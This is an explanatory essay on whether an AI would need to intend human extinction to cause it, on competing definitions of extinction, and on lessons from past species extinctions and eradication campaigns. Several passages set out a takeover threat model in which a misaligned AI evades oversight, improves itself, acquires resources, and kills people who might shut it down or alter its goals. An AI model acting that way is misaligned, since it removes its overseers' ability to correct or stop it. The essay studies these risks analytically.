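# Must an AI intend human extinction for it to happen, and how hard would it be to eliminate everyone?

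## The question and what it means to intend an outcome

Human extinction means that no living human remains. For years, whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this was a question for specialists, but in September 2026 it became front-page news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to), replied that Coxon was right and put the odds above one in ten within a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

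Coxon and Hubinger fear superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best human at every mental task. Hubinger said current models pose no extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that they are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity to that degree, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

The people giving the warnings also differed in what they claimed. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which could cover many outcomes other than extinction. But Nate Soares told CNN, in a story that Scripps News carried, that he meant everyone on the planet, "like the last human drawing the last breath". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In his essay *How to Stop AI From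 Killing Humanity*, he calls human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

CNN's reporter asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a design on a screen is far from something that works in the physical world, and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy based on the claim. Soares thinks the specific method does not matter, because a system that keeps improving itself would find methods no human has thought of.

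That reply has some merit, since a person can expect to lose a lawsuit to a far better lawyer without knowing which motion will decide it. But it also means that most evidence cannot test the claim, which was Khlaaf's complaint. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reported that Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but still finds the account plausible. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays his further point that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect the killing to come from.

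Much of this argument conflates two questions. The first is whether an AI could kill everyone, which depends on weapons, factories, geography and how hard people are to find. The second is whether it would have to be trying to. Xing's objection concerns only the first. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, mostly addresses the second. It argues that everything people attribute to an AI comes down at some level to human activity, so the humans are the ones to watch. Soares says that an AI would not need to be malevolent. A reader could accept that and still agree with Xing that an AI could not kill everyone.

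### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not want. A company could make one by accident because of how modern AI systems are developed. In an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Soares describes them as grown rather than built (Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a line of code and change it. Developers of a modern AI instead gather enormous amounts of data and computing power and run a process that repeatedly adjusts trillions of numbers until the machine can hold a conversation. They understand this process but not the numbers it produces. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, as one did a few years ago, there is no line of code behind the threat that they could delete.

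This explains why an AI might do things nobody asked for, but it takes a separate argument to show that such behaviour amounts to a lasting aim the system would pursue despite resistance.

A misaligned aim also doesn't have to be sinister. In the best-known illustration, from 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an advanced AI whose owners tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper clip factories, though nobody gave it a reason to dislike people.

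An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs, whether or not people die. International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* describes the sequence Soares fears, in which an AI evades oversight, improves its own capabilities, acquires resources, and builds infrastructure that makes it less dependent on human operators. The last step matters a great deal for extinction because an AI that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations and replaced broken parts would soon stop running too.

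### Five ways an outcome can relate to intention

Stephen Hawking used the example of a dam to explain the worry about AI. The real risk "isn't malice but competence", he wrote in answers that Tegmark (2015) published in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. The physicist Max Tegmark tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, adding that this person would not go out of their way to stomp on an ant on the sidewalk. The example is a good one, but it shows only one way a death can relate to what somebody wanted. If a village stood in place of the anthill and the director of a power company closed the gates of a new dam, the valley would fill and everyone in the village would drown.

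The director may have had the dam built to drown the villagers because he hates them. In that case, he intends their deaths as an end, something he wants for its own sake.

Or the director may have nothing against them, but drown them because they have gone to court to stop his project and will probably win. Here he intends their deaths as a means. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a paper that adapts legal ideas of intent to software, requires that an agent that directly intends a result also intend whatever steps it must bring about to get there. The director can therefore intend their deaths without wanting them, and may be sorry the whole time.

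In the third version, the director knows about the village but closes the gates because he wants the electricity. The deaths are a foreseen side effect, and an empty valley would have suited him just as well. Hawking's anthill example describes the same kind of case. An AI that acted as the director does would be an indifferent AI, meaning one that gives human survival no weight either way.

In the fourth version, the survey missed the village. The director caused the deaths without knowing he would, so they were an unforeseen side effect, and he did not intend them under any ordinary definition of intent.

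In the fifth version, nobody directs the outcome. Forty farms upstream each own a small dam, and in a wet spring each farmer opens the gates to save the dam wall. One release would have put some water in the village's cellars, but all forty together flood the village, though no farmer chose that. Unlike the other versions, this one describes a group, and any individual farmer may or may not have foreseen the flood. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, puts such cases in a separate category, for harm from AI that a diffuse collection of creators built and for which nobody is uniquely accountable. It also notes that where several AI systems with different objectives interact, there may be no well-defined "creator's intent". *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that AI systems now train other AI systems and launch sub-agents, which lengthens the chain between creators and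 harm. Both papers are about accountability, though, and there can be nobody to hold accountable even for a harm that somebody intended. The papers make a disaster that nobody chose easier to imagine, but they don't show that one is likely.

Soares' remark that no malevolence is needed covers two of these cases. Sometimes he describes an AI that treats people as obstacles because they might restrict its resources, alter its goals or shut it down. That AI would kill people as a means to its goals. At other times he describes AIs that want more computers, do not care about people, and "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". There the deaths are a side effect that does not help the AIs get what they want.

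### How to tell the cases apart

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention in artificial agents, tests whether an agent intended an outcome by asking if the agent would find some other action just as good, supposing that action led to the same outcome. The paper's example is a robot surgeon whose operation kills the patient. If the patient were certain to die without surgery too, the robot would still prefer to operate, because it wanted the patient to live. So it did not intend the death.

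The same test distinguishes the directors. Suppose the villagers were certain to die of something else even if the gates stayed open. The director who hates them and the one with the lawsuit could both leave the gates open, since they would get what they wanted either way. The director who wants electricity would still close the gates, because the deaths don't help him get it.

A test like this also partly answers the common objection that saying an AI "wants" something treats a machine as if it had a human mind. The Los Angeles Times column quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that people in the field apply words such as "thinking" and "understanding" too glibly to computer processing. The test concerns only what a system would choose if the facts were different, so it doesn't require the system to have feelings or consciousness. The result does depend on what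 the system treats as causing what, which is not easy to find out for a present-day model.

The line between intended and unintended harm is less clear than the dam example suggests. Philosophers have argued for centuries over the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. Some harms are so close to the means that separating the two seems artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this the problem of closeness. The director with the lawsuit, for example, might insist that he intended only to put water where the villagers were standing. The law often treats a result as intended if it was extremely likely to follow from the act, an idea that goes back to Jeremy Bentham's "oblique" intention. By that standard, the director who wanted electricity also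 intended the deaths. That may be the right way to assign guilt, but it ignores the difference between an AI that needs people dead and one that does not care whether they die.

People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they think it is bad, according to research by Joshua Knobe that the encyclopedia cites. Few results are worse than extinction, so we should expect people to see intention in accounts of it whether or not the evidence supports that reading.

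The doctrine of double effect uses the distinction to help judge what was permissible. With AI, the distinction is mainly useful for predicting what happens next. If some villagers climb out of the valley, the director who hates them sends boats after them. The one with the lawsuit goes after anybody who could still sue. The one who wants electricity leaves them alone, unless he later decides to raise the water. Total elimination, the killing of every human down to the last isolated groups, depends mostly on what happens to survivors like these. RAND researchers have concluded that extinction would take an actor who seeks it.

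### Whose intention, and why it matters

That actor could be a person, so someone else may intend an outcome that the AI does not. The program that works the dam's gates has no intentions, but it will drown the village if the director types the command. Gulf News reports that many AI researchers see the main danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. An AI can also get the facts wrong while serving a human purpose. The Los Angeles Times column describes a US strike at the outset of the Iran war that hit a primary school and killed as many as 180 people, after the military relied on AI to identify the target.

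Whether extinction requires intent affects what developers should look for in AI systems. If an AI must intend extinction to cause it, then testing for hostile aims and watching for plans to harm people are good safeguards, and developers can be reassured about this danger if they find neither. If intent isn't required, a system could pass all such tests without deceiving anyone and still cause human extinction.

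How much such a search would miss depends on the case. An AI that would kill as a means might show no hostility until people got in its way, so testers would have to create that situation. If the deaths were a foreseen side effect, the system's reasoning might contain a prediction of them. An unforeseen side effect would leave nothing inside the machine to find, just as a perfect inspection of every dam in the forty farms example would find nothing wrong. People would have to work out the consequences themselves.

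### The ladder of severity

People mean different things by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out. Some mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It helps to distinguish four outcomes. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Some surveys set the threshold at 10%, or about 830 million deaths today. Civilisational collapse is the loss of states, industry and large-scale trade, with people still alive. The third outcome is AI takeover, and the fourth and most severe is extinction.

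No step implies the next. A catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave most governments standing. A collapse could delay an AI takeover, since an AI needs electricity and spare parts. And a takeover could leave everybody alive. Israel Hayom (2026) mentions researchers who expect enfeeblement, in which humanity gradually hands over control until it can no longer grasp its own future, and others who think AI systems might one day treat people as people treat animals. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, kept the steps separate in his warning. He expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, but he wrote only that "most people could die" if that happens.

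Extinction could also happen without an AI takeover, since people might destroy one another with weapons that AI helped them make. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, including permanent loss of control, so a warning of "existential" risk may refer to an outcome in which nobody has died. Even a disaster that killed 99.9% of the people now alive would fall far short of extinction, because more than eight million would survive.

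## Whether surviving groups change what counts as extinction

A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, perhaps in highland valleys, Arctic towns and island villages with few ways of reaching one another. Worse disasters might leave 3,000 people, all on one island, or 40 in a sealed shelter. An AI might also take over, kill nearly everyone and keep a few hundred people in an enclosure, where it feeds them and decides how many children they have.

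If human extinction means that no living human remains, humanity has survived in all four cases. But biologists, forecasters and philosophers also use looser definitions, and under some of them humanity counts as extinct in the case of the 3,000 islanders. Any estimate of how hard extinction would be to cause needs a definition first, because killing the last few thousand people may be a very different task from killing the first eight billion.

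### Definitions from biology

The strictest standard in wide use comes from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species. It lists a species as Extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", as quoted in the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*. Biologists may presume this once exhaustive surveys, over a period that suits the species' life cycle, have failed to find a single individual. They need to be careful because species presumed extinct sometimes turn up again. The rule would never be applied to humans, because nobody would be left to record their extinction. The 40 people in the shelter would have no way of knowing whether they were the last if their radio stayed silent.

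The same criteria have a category called Extinct in the Wild, for a species known to survive only in cultivation, in captivity or as a naturalised population well outside its past range. Humans who survived only in the AI's enclosure would probably fall into this category.

"Functional extinction" is a looser term with two meanings. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, defines it in its glossary as a population becoming so small that it no longer has any functional importance. Even 800,000 people might meet that definition, since they would have little effect on the world's forests or climate. Other biologists use the term for a species that still has living members but has lost the ability to reproduce and recover. The 40 people in the shelter may well have reached that point, but the 800,000 probably have not.

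Whether a group can recover depends partly on whether it is a viable population, meaning one large and varied enough to be likely to persist over many generations. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that the minimum for humans may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000, so the 3,000 islanders may or may not be enough. The total number of survivors can also mislead, because if the 800,000 lived in 8,000 groups of a hundred that never met, each group would face the problems of a very small population.

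A group can stop being viable long before its last member dies. If a baby is born in the shelter in the year the doors close, the last death there might come ninety years later.

Conservationists have noticed that how people define "extinction" also affects how alarming a claim sounds. Researchers writing for the World Economic Forum (2016) describe their 2008 paper, which sorted several types of "extinction" to understand the rhetorical power of each.

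### Thresholds and deadlines

Forecasters need a question with a clear answer, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted humanity as extinct if the world population fell below 5,000. In this 2022 contest, experts and skilled forecasters estimated existential risks and tried to change one another's minds. Under its rule, humanity would count as extinct even if the 3,000 islanders were still alive.

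The tournament's question is about whether the population will fall below 5,000, so a forecast for it is not quite a forecast that everyone will die. A threshold has some appeal, since a group that small might not last. But the chance of strict extinction by a given date can be no higher than the chance that the population has fallen below 5,000 at some point by then, and it could be a good deal lower if small groups tend to survive.

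Another option is to set a deadline. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of an AI takeover, as a result of it. Under this definition, the takeover would have caused extinction if it led the shelter's families to die out after a century, but not if they lasted four centuries. Without some limit on time and cause, almost any disaster could eventually count as the cause of extinction, because no species lasts forever.

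The essay also defines death unusually. It counts a person as dead if the AI rewires them, without their informed consent, to have wildly different preferences. Someone who agrees to have their brain scanned and run on a computer is still alive under this definition. Humanity could therefore be extinct in a world full of healthy human bodies. And the essay doesn't call it extinction if people who could have carried on make an informed choice to stop.

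### Replacement by successors

Torres' book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes at least six types of extinction. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) applies three of them to AI. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when it dies out forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

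Suppose an AI kills everyone to make paper clips. Torres calls this terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. It is also normative extinction, because a machine that only makes paper clips is a poor successor.

These distinctions matter because some people would welcome terminal extinction if the right successors followed. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that thinking machines would replace the human race. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we might have a strong moral reason to replace our species with artificial creatures that would live better lives.

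Other writers define "human" to include the successors. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that under Bostrom's definition, an AI that killed every person on Earth would itself belong to humanity, so human extinction would not have happened.

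Torres is right to distinguish these two meanings of extinction, but also warns that people who hold such views don't care about the fate of actual humans when they speak of extinction. That isn't true of everyone who gives the warnings. Soares, for example, means the death of every living person. An AI that kills everyone to make paper clips would be a disaster under either meaning. The two meanings lead to different judgments mainly when the people are gone but their successors are admirable.

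The table below assumes that an AI takeover caused the deaths in every case.

| Definition | 800,000 scattered survivors | 3,000 on one island | 40 in a shelter | A few hundred kept alive by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last individual has died (IUCN) | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, but Extinct in the Wild |
| Too few to matter (IPBES) | Arguably functionally extinct | Functionally extinct | Functionally extinct | Functionally extinct |
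| No viable population remains | Not extinct, if enough groups can meet | Disputed | Probably functionally extinct | Depends on how the AI manages them |
| Fewer than 5,000 people (the tournament) | Not extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| All dead within 300 years because of the takeover (Redwood Research) | Extinct only if every group dies out in time | Extinct only if the islanders die out in time | Extinct if their families die out in time | Not extinct if the AI keeps them going |
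| Terminal or final extinction (Torres) | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |

### Parfit's two gaps

None of these definitions explains why the survivors should matter so much. If eight billion people have died, it may seem almost indecent to care whether 40 people are left or none.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

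At today's population, the war that kills 99% of people would kill about 8.2 billion and leave 83 million, who would also die in the war that kills everyone. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. But Parfit was thinking of what the 83 million survivors could still do. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for a very long time, so almost all of human history could lie ahead of us, and it would be lost if everyone died.

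The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years with a steady population and people live for a century. That is about 60,000 future people for every person now alive. Someone who cares less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and moral progress could also accept Parfit's conclusion, since extinction would end these too.

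The argument assumes that the 83 million recover. If they die out over a few generations, the war that killed 99% has also destroyed humanity's future, and the difference in badness between the two wars is much smaller. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) describes Parfit as holding that the badness skyrockets when the last human dies. But if the reason is the lost future, the jump should come when recovery becomes impossible, which could happen while 40 people are still alive in a shelter.

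### Replies from those who put present deaths first

Some philosophers deny that the missing future is a loss to anyone. They argue that people who never exist cannot miss anything, and that nobody is left to be worse off once the last person has died. Torres, who holds a qualified version of this position, calls such theories equivalence views because they hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. On these views, going from 99% dead to 100% dead is terrible only because another 83 million people die.

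Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that we have no duty to keep the species going, since there is nothing bad about people choosing not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction but did no involuntary harm to anyone now alive.

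Torres imagines an AI persuading everyone in the world not to have children. Narveson would have no objection to the resulting extinction if the AI's arguments were honest and people chose freely. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick did not object to individual celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

I doubt that either side can prove its case to the other, because they disagree about whether there can be a loss that nobody suffers. Still, they agree about more than this example suggests. Both think it would be monstrous for an AI to kill eight billion people, but they disagree about how much worse it would be if the AI also killed the rest.

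Even someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now can think the last deaths would be worse than the same number of deaths in another catastrophe. In a disaster, people often console one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. Torres argues that if it were, and people knew it, their despair would add a kind of suffering that other catastrophes don't usually cause.

Parfit's view has awkward implications too. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who shares it, has argued that, other things equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Many readers will take that as a reason to re-examine the premises.

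### What the public thinks of the two gaps

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and left out the word "peace" because it has pleasant associations. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and total death last then had to say which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

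Of the 257 people who saw this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23%) thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater, so Parfit had guessed right about most people.

To find out why, the researchers gave other groups of about 250 people altered versions. When the victims were zebras, 44% thought the step to extinction was the greater one. When the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them, 47% did. The figure was 50% among people who were briefly reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future with no war, crime or depression.

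Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes after. The zebra and sterility versions support that, since both make the immediate harm feel less pressing. I'm less sure about the jump from 50% to 77%. The description of utopia also told participants that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size", whereas the reminder said only that recovery was possible. Some people may have been responding to the certainty of recovery as well as the quality of the future.

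When the team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, 19% chose the step to extinction in the plain version, 35% in the zebra version, 39% in the version with the reminder and 67% in the utopian one. In the sterility version 29% chose it, which was not a statistically significant rise over the plain version. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% chose it in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. But about a third of the students who saw the plain version had ranked the outcomes in some other order, so the researchers never asked them about the gaps.

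People who care most about existential risk gave very different answers. The researchers recruited 71 people, mostly through a newsletter and social media groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking sided with Parfit. The sample is small, and many of them had probably seen his argument before. Even so, the result helps explain why specialists treat extinction as a separate category while much of the public sees "nearly everyone dies" and "everyone dies" as roughly equivalent.

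People do think about the future when they are asked about extinction alone. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. But only about two-thirds of the American participants and 70% of the Chinese participants called it bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. When asked to rank eight issues for society to prioritise, Americans put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

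### Survivors without a future

If Parfit is right about why extinction is so bad, outcomes that people survive could be nearly as bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) restates Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which includes such outcomes if they permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord treats extinction as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Human extinction*. The others are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

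By this test, the 3,000 islanders, who would count as extinct under the tournament's definition, have not suffered an existential catastrophe if their descendants eventually rebuild. The people in the AI's enclosure have suffered one if they can never get out, even if they are well fed and the AI lets them multiply into the billions, because it would still decide everything about their future.

The concept of existential catastrophe is useful, but it depends heavily on what somebody thinks humanity's potential is. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. On that view, a peaceful and prosperous world that many people would consider a good outcome could qualify simply because its people had to remain human forever.

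### Which definition to use

The IUCN's rule suits biologists, who need to know whether any members of a species are still alive. It also suits a warning that AI will kill everyone, because most people who hear that warning take it to mean that nobody survives. A forecaster may have good reasons to prefer a threshold of 5,000 people or 300 years, as long as the threshold is reported with the percentage. A newspaper that reports the probability of fewer than 5,000 survivors as the chance that everybody dies is making a stronger claim than the forecasters did.

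Narveson would want to know how many people die and how much they suffer. Parfit would also want to know whether the survivors can recover. It is better to report all of this than to ask whether an outcome "counts" as extinction, because in ethics the choice of a word tends to settle the argument in advance.

A government needs several definitions of extinction because the same precaution won't help in every case. Food stocks and well-supplied islands might save people after a global catastrophe, and could determine whether 3,000 survivors ever become 30,000. They would do nothing for people already held captive by an AI, who would have needed help before the takeover.

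People can exaggerate the danger by switching definitions. An argument that AI systems will take permanent control supports a claim about existential catastrophe, but someone claiming extinction must also explain why the AI would kill the people it controls.

The same move can also make the danger look smaller than it is. A critic might show that no AI could track down every fishing village in the Pacific and conclude that fears of extinction are overblown, but the critic could be right about extinction even if eight billion people died.

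The choice of definition also affects whether an AI would have to intend extinction. Suppose an indifferent AI ruined farming across the world and only 3,000 islanders survived the famine. This would count as human extinction under the tournament's definition, even though the AI had never tried to find and kill anyone. Under the strict definition, the islanders would also have to die, and a full account of extinction would need to include what killed them.

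## What past extinctions and eradication campaigns show

People have driven hundreds of species to extinction and have run long campaigns to wipe out certain diseases and pests. The extinctions show whether a population can disappear without anyone wanting it to, and the campaigns show how hard it is to eliminate the last few members.

### Species that people ended without meaning to

The IUCN's list of extinct species goes back to 1500. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species among the 163,022 the IUCN had assessed, or about 0.6%. Other recent counts are 912 and 953.

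People rarely wanted any of these species gone. According to The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries*, species that people carried to new places contributed to about 300 of the 953 extinctions and were the only listed cause of 42% of those 300. Many were rats, pigs and goats that ate or outcompeted an island's native species, as Stolte (2025) explains in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. On continents, habitat loss did the most damage. A captain whose ship carried rats ashore didn't intend to kill the island's birds, and a farmer who drained a marsh may not have known about the snail species living there.

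Hunting is a more complicated case because hunters do mean to kill each animal. When Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, they found nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms. The settlers hunted the adults, ate the eggs and burned much of the forest. All nine species were gone within about 150 years, though there were probably no more than a few thousand settlers. They killed each bird for food, but they had no reason to want the moa extinct and good reason to want more of them. An AI could likewise have a reason for each killing without aiming to kill everyone.

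Hunters may keep pursuing a species after it becomes scarce if rarity raises the price of each animal. Sailors killed the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, for meat, oil and feathers. As the birds became rare, museums and private collectors paid more for specimens. In June 1844, men landed on the Icelandic island of Eldey and killed the last confirmed breeding pair to sell to a dealer. They hunted these birds because they were so rare, though no collector stood to gain from the extinction itself.

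Hunters gave up on the passenger pigeon before it went extinct. North America had perhaps three to five billion of these birds in the early 1800s, and professional hunters used the telegraph and railways to follow the great flocks. By the 1890s too few birds remained to be worth hunting. But the species bred in enormous colonies, and the small flocks that remained dwindled anyway. The last bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

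### Species that people tried to end

The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is the best-known victim of deliberate persecution. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936, two months after the government protected the species. Habitat loss and perhaps disease also contributed to the extinction. Even in this case, the farmers mostly killed thylacines to protect their sheep.

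Other persecuted animals have done much better. The United States government kills more than 60,000 coyotes in a typical year, and ranchers and hunters kill many more, yet coyotes now live across far more of North America than they did in 1800. Rats have also survived centuries of attempts to get rid of them.

Settlers in the American West may have wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust by accident, after deliberate efforts to kill it had failed. Its swarms stripped farms across the region in the 1870s, and several states paid bounties for dead locusts and their eggs. These efforts made little difference to swarms that may have contained trillions of insects. But between outbreaks the locusts retreated to breed in certain mountain valleys, where settlers ploughed and irrigated the land and grazed cattle. Nobody has reliably recorded a living one since 1902.

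People's wishes have been a poor guide to which species survive. A species' range and breeding rate have mattered more, as has whether the pressure on it continues when nobody is paying attention. Rats on an island keep eating eggs until there are none left, and a drained marsh stays drained, so a species can die out without anyone hunting down its last members.

### Why disease rarely finishes a species

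Disease also spreads without anyone directing it, so it could plausibly cause an extinction that nobody intended. But Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*, found that the IUCN listed infection as a contributing factor in fewer than 4% of the 833 known extinctions since 1500, and for fewer than 8% of the 2,852 species that were critically endangered at the time.

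There is a theoretical reason to expect low figures. Suppose that in a herd of 1,000 animals, each sick one infects four others before it dies or recovers. If transmission depends on how crowded the animals are, each sick animal will infect two others when 500 are left and one other when 250 are left. Below 250, each case produces less than one new case on average, so the outbreak fades while some animals are still alive.

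Epidemiologists can write this as R = βNT, where R is the number of new cases from each existing case. N is the number of animals that can catch the disease, T is how long a sick animal stays infectious, and β is the rate at which it infects any one of those animals. The disease declines once R falls below 1, which happens when N is less than 1/(βT). In the herd, βT is 0.004, so the threshold is 250 animals.

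De Castro and Bolker (2005) explain in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* that in the simplest models of this kind, the parasite always dies out before its host. The exceptions mentioned most often in the field studies they reviewed are a population that was already small before the disease arrived and the presence of a reservoir, meaning another host or a place where the disease can persist. A small population can die out by chance even as the disease is fading. A reservoir keeps infecting the vulnerable species however rare it becomes.

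McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, write that the spread of some diseases depends little on crowding, because animals seek out mates even when there are few of them, and mosquitoes seek out hosts. At least 12 species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around 1900, about when avian malaria was first detected there. Several surviving species now live only at high altitudes, where it is too cold for malaria to spread.

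The most serious counterexample is chytridiomycosis, an amphibian skin disease caused by two species of fungus. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it to declines in at least 501 species, 6.5% of described amphibian species. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Almost all the damage came from one of the two fungi. It infects many species, some of which carry it without much harm, so it can keep killing a vulnerable frog species long after that species has become scarce.

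The figures are contested. Lambert and Womack (2020), in *Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, called the data and methods deficient and said nobody yet knew how many species the disease had affected. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment*, called this critique narrow and stood by the count of 501 species. Much of the evidence is retrospective, because many of the frogs had declined before anyone discovered the fungus in 1998. But *Ongoing declines for the world’s amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, a later global assessment, says further studies support the fungus as the most likely cause of many declines that had puzzled biologists.

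Even if the numbers are right, 411 of the 501 species are still alive somewhere. Species with large ranges declined less, perhaps because some of their members lived where conditions did not suit the fungus. Scheele and colleagues warn that this pattern could partly be an illusion, since it is easier to be sure that a frog has disappeared from a small area than from a large one. A surviving species that had declined by more than 90% had less than a one in ten chance of showing signs of recovery, other things being equal.

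The 4% figure is probably too low. Black rats reached Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean in 1899, and within a decade both of its native rat species seem to have died out. Researchers suspect a parasite that the black rats carried, because its genetic traces appear in native rats collected after the black rats arrived but not in those collected before. They could make this comparison only because museums happened to hold specimens from both periods. McCallum and colleagues point out that nobody has such samples for almost any other historical extinction. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, also conclude that the role of disease may have been underestimated.

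People live in nearly every climate, which should help them as it seems to have helped the wide-ranging frogs. People would also notice a plague and could keep away from one another, which slows transmission before anyone has died. But the threshold only protects people from a disease that spreads by itself. Someone could keep starting new outbreaks to kill the survivors, but that person would be seeking extinction.

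### The price of the last cases

In eradication campaigns, by contrast, people are trying to reduce the number to zero. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, or roughly $23 million a year. If spending was even across the years, it came to about $2 per case in 1967 and about $7,000 per case in 1977, when Somalia reported about 3,200 cases.

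The smallpox campaign spent more and more of its money on searching for cases. In India, health workers visited more than 100 million homes, and officials raised the reward for reporting a case as the disease became rarer. By 1978 the WHO was offering $1,000 for a report.

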